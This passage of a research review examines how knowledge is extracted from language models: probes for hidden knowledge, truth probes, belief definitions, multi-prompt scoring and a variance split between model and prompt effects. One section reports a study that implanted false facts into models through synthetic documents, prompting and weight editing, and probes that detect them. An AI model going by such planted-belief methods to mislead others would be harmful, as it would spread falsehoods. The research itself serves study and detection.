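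Allen-Zhu and Li also found ways to make such facts easier to retrieve. When the training text included varied biographies of some people, the models also answered more questions correctly about the others. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training from the start gave 86.6 per cent accuracy on questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. But these models were trained only on the biographies and questions, so the percentages don't apply to models trained on the web. The probe was also fairly powerful, with about 100,000 adjustable numbers besides the classifier itself, but it was equally powerful for both models, so the contrast between them is still valid.

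Retrieval by name may also explain some of the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their probe reads the model's hidden state after the model has been given the answer. If the model can recall a book from its author's name but not the author from the book's title, it could recognise the author when given the name but never produce the name itself. This would be the same imbalance as the one between direct and reversed questions.

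### A probe is also an extractor

Researchers who use a probe don't have to interpret what the model writes, but they do have to choose the training examples, the layer and the text that the model reads first. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a temperature of 2, then kept the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions. They reasoned that with other examples, the probe might learn to detect whether the model knew the answer to a question, which would not help it choose between two answers. The precaution is sensible, but they did not test how much the choice of examples affected the result.

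Truth probes are meant to separate true statements from false ones on any subject, but their accuracy can depend heavily on the training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used Azaria and Mitchell's method to train such probes on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The training statements covered animals, cities, inventions and other topics, but not science. At one of the layers tested, the probe classified 82.1 per cent of statements about science correctly. Accuracy fell to 37.3 per cent on negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

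That is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so this one seems to have ignored it much of the time. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 56.8 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that accompanies truth in the training statements but not in general. They expected more negated examples to improve the probe but doubted this would solve the general problem, because a probe can always fail on a kind of sentence it has not seen.

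One reply is that a bad probe doesn't prove the model has no internal record of truth, just as a bad prompt doesn't prove it lacks a fact. The experiment is stronger evidence against trusting a probe outside the conditions it was tested in.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested the effect of context. They trained probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models, using each statement in two versions, one calling an answer correct and the other calling it incorrect. They then placed a relevant sentence, an unrelated sentence or random characters before the statement, and compared how far the probe's probability moved:

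error = change caused by irrelevant text ÷ change caused by the relevant sentence

For the smaller Llama 2 model on school science questions, one probe classified 93 per cent of statements correctly, but its error was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. The error should be zero, and these values mean that meaningless text moved the probe's verdict about as much as evidence did. Training the probe on statements with relevant context reduced the errors to 0.52 and 0.58. When Schouten and colleagues used the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" instead of a probe, the errors were 0.96 and 0.90. Reading the hidden states therefore did not by itself remove the sensitivity to the prompt.

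Their results are also evidence against the objection that probes find only by-products of truth. When they shifted the hidden states of a premise away from "true" along the direction the probe had found, the probability of statements that follow from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of statements that contradict it rose. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it relates sentences. However, they measured the effect with the same probe direction, so it is unclear how much the shift would change what the model writes.

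Training a probe without labelled examples doesn't avoid these problems. One method looks for a direction in which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one. Schouten and colleagues note that properties other than truth can satisfy this condition, such as whether most people believe the statement. Truth and popular belief would coincide for many well-known facts, but they differ for common misconceptions.

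### Is the knowledge already in the output?

More recent work questions whether probes find anything that the outputs lack. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites two 2025 studies on predicting whether a model's answer is right. One traced much of the probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions. The other found that a predictor trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes made for a single model. Such predictors may mostly be detecting which questions are hard. This objection applies less to *Inside-Out*, which only compares answers to the same question.

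*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. When a model judges whether a statement is valid, its verdict is "yes" if its margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), is above zero. Rodriguez and colleagues used this same margin as their validator score.

The margins ranked valid statements above invalid ones well, with scores of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe improved the ranking by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The verdicts were still often wrong because the cutoff between yes and no was in the wrong place. Suppose a true statement has a margin of 2 and a false one a margin of −2, and a new prompt lowers both by 3. The model now rejects both, but the true one still ranks higher, and adding 3 back to every margin corrects the verdicts. Across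 90 combinations of model and prompt, the verdicts closely followed the position of the cutoff, while the ranking barely changed.

If the same is true of factual questions, some of the prompt sensitivity in a knowledge base comes from recording verdicts instead of margins, which would be steadier. A builder could store the margins and use a few known facts to set the cutoff for each prompt.

But a misplaced cutoff doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. P(True) uses only the two options "correct" and "incorrect", so it ranks answers in the same order as the margin, apart from rounding, and K doesn't depend on the cutoff. The probe still ranked answers better. Another result in the 2026 paper is a more serious challenge. When models generated their own answers, a baseline using ten surface features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes on new data. Running this baseline on the candidates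 from *Inside-Out* would show how much of the 40 per cent lead depends on the hidden states.

### Implanted facts

When an ordinary model fails to answer a question correctly, researchers cannot be sure whether it lacks the fact or the question was poor. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that studies of outputs and hidden states rarely check their conclusions against what the model saw in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model a chosen fact and then testing which questions recover it.

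Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods, mostly on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

- **Prompting.** They had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and used the one that worked best.
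- **Editing.** A program called AlphaEdit changed selected weights to replace one answer with another.
- **Training on synthetic documents.** A language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true. They trained the model on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They measured what they call belief depth in three ways. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states for the fact resembled those for true statements.

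Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Editing worked poorly on nearly every test. Models trained on synthetic documents used the facts widely and mostly maintained them through four rounds of debate with another model, except for the most obvious falsehoods. In a separate test on a Qwen3 model, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. The variety of the documents was an important reason the facts carried over to new tasks, much as varied biographies had made facts easier to recall.

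A model could affirm an implanted fact when asked one kind of question and reject it when asked another. The model trained on the false inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. An extractor that queried the model for the law directly would probably have stored the false version, while a filter that prompted the same model to criticise the result might have removed it.

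A standard truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, classified most of the facts implanted through prompting and synthetic documents as true and the original facts as false. It did so even for prompted facts that the model would abandon when challenged, which is a reason not to rely on the probe alone to determine what a model believes.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model into which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. They trained the probe on these facts and 20 others that they had not implanted, and always tested it on a fact left out of its training. The probe identified most of the false facts as false. It missed only facts from synthetic documents about recent events, including all those set after the model's training data ended.

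A probe can separate implanted facts from genuine ones even when the model does not disbelieve the implanted ones. The stricter probe partly detected how "normal" a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The two probes were also run on different models, so their results are not exactly comparable.

Slocum and colleagues left ambiguous replies out of their scores. For questions about events after the end of the training data, they also left out refusals. The original model refused about half of those questions and the trained model about a fifth. A refusal leaves a gap in a knowledge base, so someone building one would recover fewer of these facts than the scores suggest.

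The method could also measure how much an extractor misses. A builder could train an open model on facts about invented people, run the full crawl, and count how many of those facts reach the knowledge base. Because 40,000 documents per fact is far more than an obscure official gets on the web, the builder should vary the number of documents from one upwards, as well as the order in which the documents give the facts. Repeating the crawl with another prompt would show which facts only one prompt recovers and which facts neither recovers.

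## Separating the model's share from the extractor's

To separate the model's share of a knowledge base from the extractor's, researchers first have to decide what it means for a model to know a fact. Under the most generous rule, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly on at least one prompt. Under stricter rules, it must answer correctly on most prompts or on every reasonable one. On Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA paraphrases, GPT-4.1 scores 49, 38 and 25 per cent under these three rules, respectively.

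### What counts as knowing

Fierro and colleagues point out that tests like LAMA use a generous rule that credits a model with a fact if it answers one wording correctly. A model could complete "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with Hamburg and still get credit for the fact.

"Defining Knowledge: Bridging Epistemology and Large Language Models" translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. The most demanding defines knowledge as a true "belief+". A model believes a statement if it assigns the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. For belief+, it must also believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. No finite test can confirm this, because any statement has endless consequences. A more practical definition requires only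 correct answers about relevant related facts. For example, a model that names Inter Miami as Lionel Messi's club must also answer correctly that he lives in Miami.

Under another definition, a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". In the extreme version, the bank is the model itself, and the model knows whatever it outputs. An extracted knowledge base would then be correct by definition, even if one run gave Rome as a composer's birthplace and the next gave Florence. Of the remaining two definitions, one requires a justification for the belief, and the other requires that the model arrived at it by aiming at the truth. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two professions preferred different definitions.

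In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that a bare model, meaning the trained network without the chat software around it, has no beliefs. It only computes which words are likely to come next. Predicting "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as predicting "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowledge of any fact. A complete system could have beliefs in principle, but in his view a simple question-answering program does not, because it cannot check its words against the world.

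Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" knowledge as an encyclopedia does. A knowledge base needs only that, and the term "extracted belief" means no more than that. But an encyclopedia gives every reader the same birthplace for a person, whereas a model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Dropping the word "belief" therefore doesn't settle how much of the answer comes from the prompt.

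### Belief as a pattern across answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for belief in the whole pattern of a model's answers and decisions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked about the same unknown in each case with 16 different prompts, sometimes requesting a probability and sometimes a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

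They then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision under prompt j, their formula is

log-odds(yes) = aⱼ + bⱼ × log-odds(z), with bⱼ above zero

If the model acts as though it has a belief, the z inferred from some of its answers should predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The answer to a single request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their threshold probability for answering yes was often higher when the decision was described as a bet.

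This is good evidence that strong models' answers are consistent with each other, but it bears only indirectly on extraction. Each prompt contained the patient's data or the game's transcript, so the models were judging evidence they had been given instead of recalling an obscure birthplace. The formula also gives each prompt its own a and b. If a prompt made "yes" more common in every case, the formula would treat that as a different threshold, not as inconsistency. In a knowledge base, the same shift would change which triples the builder stores.

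Smolin and Wilder also tested whether beliefs belong to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the reasoning texts. A crawl combines answers from millions of separate conversations, so a knowledge base extracted from a reasoning model may not match what any one conversation would support.

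One can also require a belief to survive an argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) challenged two generations of models on five elementary propositions, such as that the Earth is not flat, using emotional appeals and general scepticism. Some of the newer models resisted for longer, but the researchers found ways to make every model withdraw a commitment or suspend judgement. They counted a commitment as lost at a given point if this happened in at least one of five runs. They did not test people in the same way. The result suggests that the models' commitment to these propositions is not fixed. This matters less to a builder who asks plain questions, because an answer can be stable under all ordinary wordings and still change under sustained pressure.

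### The case for epistemic twins

*Epistemic Twins* argues that researchers should build large symbolic approximations of language models despite these difficulties. Benchmarks measure performance on tasks chosen in advance, and other studies trace particular outputs back to a model's weights. Both approaches find only what the experimenter thought to look for. A readable collection of a model's facts or beliefs would let people explore them without a hypothesis. GPTKB, for example, includes triples about hobbies, which nobody had specifically asked for.

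The claim that the extracted collection is the model's twin seems to need several further premises. One is that the model contains a fairly definite set of facts before anyone queries it. This is plausible for Marie Curie's birthplace in a strong model, but less so when Rome and Florence are almost equally likely answers and the prompt's wording determines which one the model gives.

Triples must also preserve most of the important information, but they leave out how probable each answer was and do not show whether the model can use a fact in both directions. Storing probabilities would help with the first problem, although they also depend on the prompt.

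GPTKB's builders chose the seed and suggested how many facts the model should give about each subject, so the claim that extraction needs no hypotheses is only partly right.

Finally, the collection must be complete and repeatable enough to represent the model. This is currently the weakest premise, since reruns in Giordano and Razniewski's experiment on ancient Babylon shared only about half of their entities. Every run would also miss facts that a model can recognise but never generates.

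Other researchers could test the knowledge base directly by writing new questions in their own words and checking how often it matches the model's answers. They would also need to compare it with a knowledge base extracted from a different model, because any two good models will agree that Curie was born in Warsaw. Shared errors would be more revealing. If the knowledge base predicts its own model's mistakes much better than the second knowledge base does, it has captured something specific to that model.

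### Averaging over prompts

If no single prompt can be trusted, one remedy is to average over many. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, do this with a score called KaRR, short for "knowledge assessment risk ratio". For a subject s, relation r and object o, it is

KaRR = √( [P(o | s, r) ÷ P(o | r)] × [P(o | s, r) ÷ P(o | s)] )

P(o | s, r) is the probability of the right object, summed over names for the object and averaged over wordings of the relation and names for the subject. P(o | r) is the average probability of the same object when the relation is asked about other subjects, and P(o | s) is its average probability when the subject is paired with other relations. P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) therefore measures how much naming Marie Curie raises the probability of Warsaw, and P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) measures how much asking for her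 birthplace raises it.

In an invented example, a model assigns Warsaw a probability of 20 per cent when prompted for Curie's birthplace, 2 per cent when prompted for other people's birthplaces and 1 per cent when prompted for other facts about Curie. The first probability is 10 times the second and 20 times the third, so KaRR is √200, or about 14. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score is above 22. Warsaw would reach that score at a probability of about 31 per cent if the other two probabilities stayed the same.

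The cutoff of 22 was chosen so that the share of facts counted as known by GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, matched human judgements on 200 facts. The same cutoff was then used for 20 models. KaRR's ranking of facts had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.17 for LAMA's. KaRR also identified 95 per cent of the facts that people judged GPT2-XL not to know reliably, though a method that called every fact unknown would have identified all of them.

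The ratios remove much of the effect of prompt bias, but they make it hard to credit the model with knowing common answers. If London has a probability of 40 per cent for other people's birthplaces, the first ratio cannot exceed 2.5. For a London-born painter, the answer then passes the cutoff only if the second ratio exceeds 193. Even if the model is certain of the birthplace, London's average probability on other questions about the painter would have to be about half a per cent or less. A painter who also lived and worked in London would probably fail.

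KaRR also depends on which names and wordings go into the average. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, correctly completed "William Shakespeare's job" as playwright, but gave "boatman" for "the job of Swan of Avon is". "Swan of Avon" is a nickname for Shakespeare, and failing to recognise it is a gap in the model's knowledge. The builder has to decide whether it counts as a gap in the model's knowledge of Shakespeare's occupation. Like PriDe, KaRR needs the model's probabilities.

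Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole range of scores that a set of prompts would produce. With I prompts and J questions, running everything takes I × J requests. Their method, PromptEval, runs a small part of these and predicts the rest from

P(prompt i gets question j right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θ measures how good the prompt is and β how hard the question is. On the MMLU exam questions, PromptEval could estimate the spread of scores across 100 prompts with about as much computation as running two. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get.

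These percentiles resemble the rules about some, most and all prompts, but they describe average scores, not single facts. The basic formula assumes that a better prompt is better for every question, so it cannot distinguish two equally good prompts that bring out different birthplaces. The MMLU results suggest that such differences are common, because the best prompts varied across subjects for most models and across models within each subject. Maia Polo and colleagues also leave open how to choose the set of prompts.

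### Splitting the disagreement

To separate the model's influence from the prompt's, a builder has to vary both in the same experiment and repeat every combination. Suppose the builder extracts the birthplaces of 100 obscure Italian composers from two models, using three prompts and running each prompt twice on each model. The table shows how many composers each run places in Rome. The figures in this example are invented.

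| Prompt | Model A, two runs | Model B, two runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In which Italian city was [name] born?" | 52, 44 | 54, 46 | 49 |
| "Where was [name] born?" | 49, 41 | 39, 31 | 40 |
| "State [name]'s place of birth." | 43, 35 | 27, 19 | 31 |
| Average | 44 | 36 | 40 |

The variance of the 12 counts is 100, and it splits into four parts:

- **Model.** A's average is 4 above the overall average of 40 and B's is 4 below, which gives 4² = 16.
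- **Prompt.** The prompts' averages are 9 above, equal to and 9 below the overall average, which gives (81 + 0 + 81) ÷ 3 = 54.
- **Interaction.** If the two effects simply added up, A would average 40 + 4 + 9 = 53 on the first prompt. It averages 48, which is 5 too few. Its other departures are +1 and +4, and B's are the reverse, so the mean square is (25 + 1 + 16) ÷ 3 = 14.
- **Chance.** Every run is 4 away from the average of its pair, which gives 16.

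These figures overstate the first three parts, because chance also moves the averages. The standard correction multiplies each variance by 12, the number of runs, and divides by the number of independent comparisons behind it (1, 2, 2 and 6). This gives mean squares of 192 for model, 324 for prompt, 84 for interaction and 32 for chance. One then subtracts the variation that would have appeared anyway:

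interaction = (84 − 32) ÷ 2 = 26

prompt = (324 − 84) ÷ 4 = 60

model = (192 − 84) ÷ 6 = 18

| Source | Share before correction, per cent | Corrected variance | Corrected share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Prompt | 54 | 60 | 44 |
| Interaction | 14 | 26 | 19 |
| Chance | 16 | 32 | 24 |

The extractor's prompt matters more than the model here. The model's share is also very uncertain, because it comes from a single comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports a similar calculation for benchmarks in which language models grade other systems' answers. Even with 42 systems, the margin of error on the variance between systems was larger than the estimate.

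Without reruns, the builder could not tell interaction from chance. But more reruns are a poor way to compare the models. With n prompts and r runs of each, the reliability of the comparison, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

reliability = model ÷ (model + interaction ÷ n + chance ÷ (n × r))

The prompt's own variance drops out because both models receive the same prompts. Running one prompt ten times gives a reliability of 18 ÷ (18 + 26 + 3.2), or 0.38. With the same number of requests, running ten prompts once each gives 18 ÷ (18 + 2.6 + 3.2), or 0.76. Reruns of a single prompt cannot raise the reliability above 18 ÷ 44, or 0.41. Anand found the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks with a single judge, and adding test questions does not raise it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit needs more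 repetitions or more models.

Changes in individual entries can cancel out in a total. To study the entries themselves, a builder would score each composer 1 if a run records Rome and 0 if it doesn't, repeat the calculation for each composer and average the results. The shares may be quite different from those for the total. On a safety benchmark in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, variation between reruns was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance of the average score.

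### Which prompts to admit

One could object to the first prompt in the example because it states that the composer was Italian. All 100 composers were Italian, but the other prompts leave this out. Removing this detail from the first prompt changes the result completely.

| Share before correction, per cent | All three prompts | Without the first | Without the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | 52 | 8 |
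| Prompt | 54 | 25 | 41 |
| Interaction | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| Chance | 16 | 20 | 32 |

With the same two models, the knowledge base seems mostly to reflect the model when the first prompt is left out, but the model hardly matters when the third is left out.

Researchers disagree about which prompts belong in the set. *Hidden Measurement Error* requires all variants to keep the same task, content, answer format and level of reasoning. That rule would exclude the first prompt and treat a request to reason step by step as a separate condition. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt and one that imitates looking up sources as samples from a wider range of common strategies. The narrow rule is better for measuring the effect of wording alone, but builders do choose between these strategies, so the broad rule is better for estimating how much two builders' results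 might differ in practice.

Anand's results show how much such a decision can matter with real data. On one benchmark, the ceiling on reliability with a single judge was 0.60 with all nine judges included and 0.80 with only the six current ones. The three he left out included a deliberately weak model. It is easy to defend excluding that model, but it is also easy to defend keeping an awkward prompt that real users might write.

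No calculation can determine which prompts to include, so "the model's share" always means its share over a stated range of prompts. A builder should choose the rule for including prompts before seeing the answers, and also report the shares under at least one other defensible rule.

### What the shares would support

A large model share, with little interaction between model and prompt, supports reading a knowledge base as a record of the model. The models would differ in the same way under any prompt, so a second builder could expect to find the same difference. A large prompt share counts against that reading, but if the prompt shifts both models equally, a comparison between them can still be sound even when neither model's count is.

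Interaction between the model and the prompt is harder to attribute to either the model or the extractor. In the example, B appears slightly more inclined than A to answer "Rome" under the first prompt, but A appears much more inclined under the other two. The difference comes from the models, but its direction depends on the prompt. Such a result describes a model under a particular prompt, so a knowledge base that omits the prompt records the result incompletely.

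Reruns can differ because the model is uncertain or because each run returns a different selection of facts, as may have happened with Hammurabi. To separate these cases, the builder has to record a missing birthplace differently from a contradictory one. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) makes a related distinction between uncertainty from paraphrasing and uncertainty from sampling. It argues that paraphrasing should account for only a small part of total uncertainty in a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches its accuracy.

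The shares measure only the sources of disagreement between runs, so they can't explain why all the runs agree on an answer. If both models answer Rome for the same 40 composers every time, all four variances are zero. The models may have learned the same facts, or all the prompts may favour Rome. The test with invented Italian names would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a builder has to publish

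A finished list of triples is not enough for anyone else to make these calculations. They also need:

- The full text of every prompt, including worked examples in their original order, and the rule for admitting prompts. Rejected prompts belong here too, because a builder who keeps only the most successful one will overstate typical performance.
- The exact model version, date, service and sampling settings, including any limit on the length of answers. In Anand's study, some reasoning models returned nothing when the limit left no room for their reasoning.
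- The raw answers from a test that runs every model with every prompt at least twice on the same randomly chosen subjects, with a label for each run. The service's response identifiers are needed as well. In Anand's study, 99.8 per cent of the repeated requests at first returned a saved copy of an earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The identifiers exposed the problem.
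- Refusals and empty answers, recorded separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* treats the variation between samples as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, so that constant refusal doesn't pass for stability.
- The filters and merging rules, with the triples before and after each step.

Such a test is cheap compared with a full crawl. Two models, three prompts and two runs on 300 subjects take 3,600 requests, which would cost less than $10 at GPTKB 1.5's average cost per entity. Yet fewer than one in four of the 628 papers in Anand's audit even stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

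A missing answer can cut a crawl off from later entities, and tests on a fixed list of subjects cannot measure this effect. The builder also needs to run repeated crawls of a small topic, varying both the model and the prompt. Giordano and Razniewski ran the closest experiments, but they changed one setting at a time and kept the prompt's wording fixed, so their results don't measure how much the prompt contributes or how it interacts with the model.
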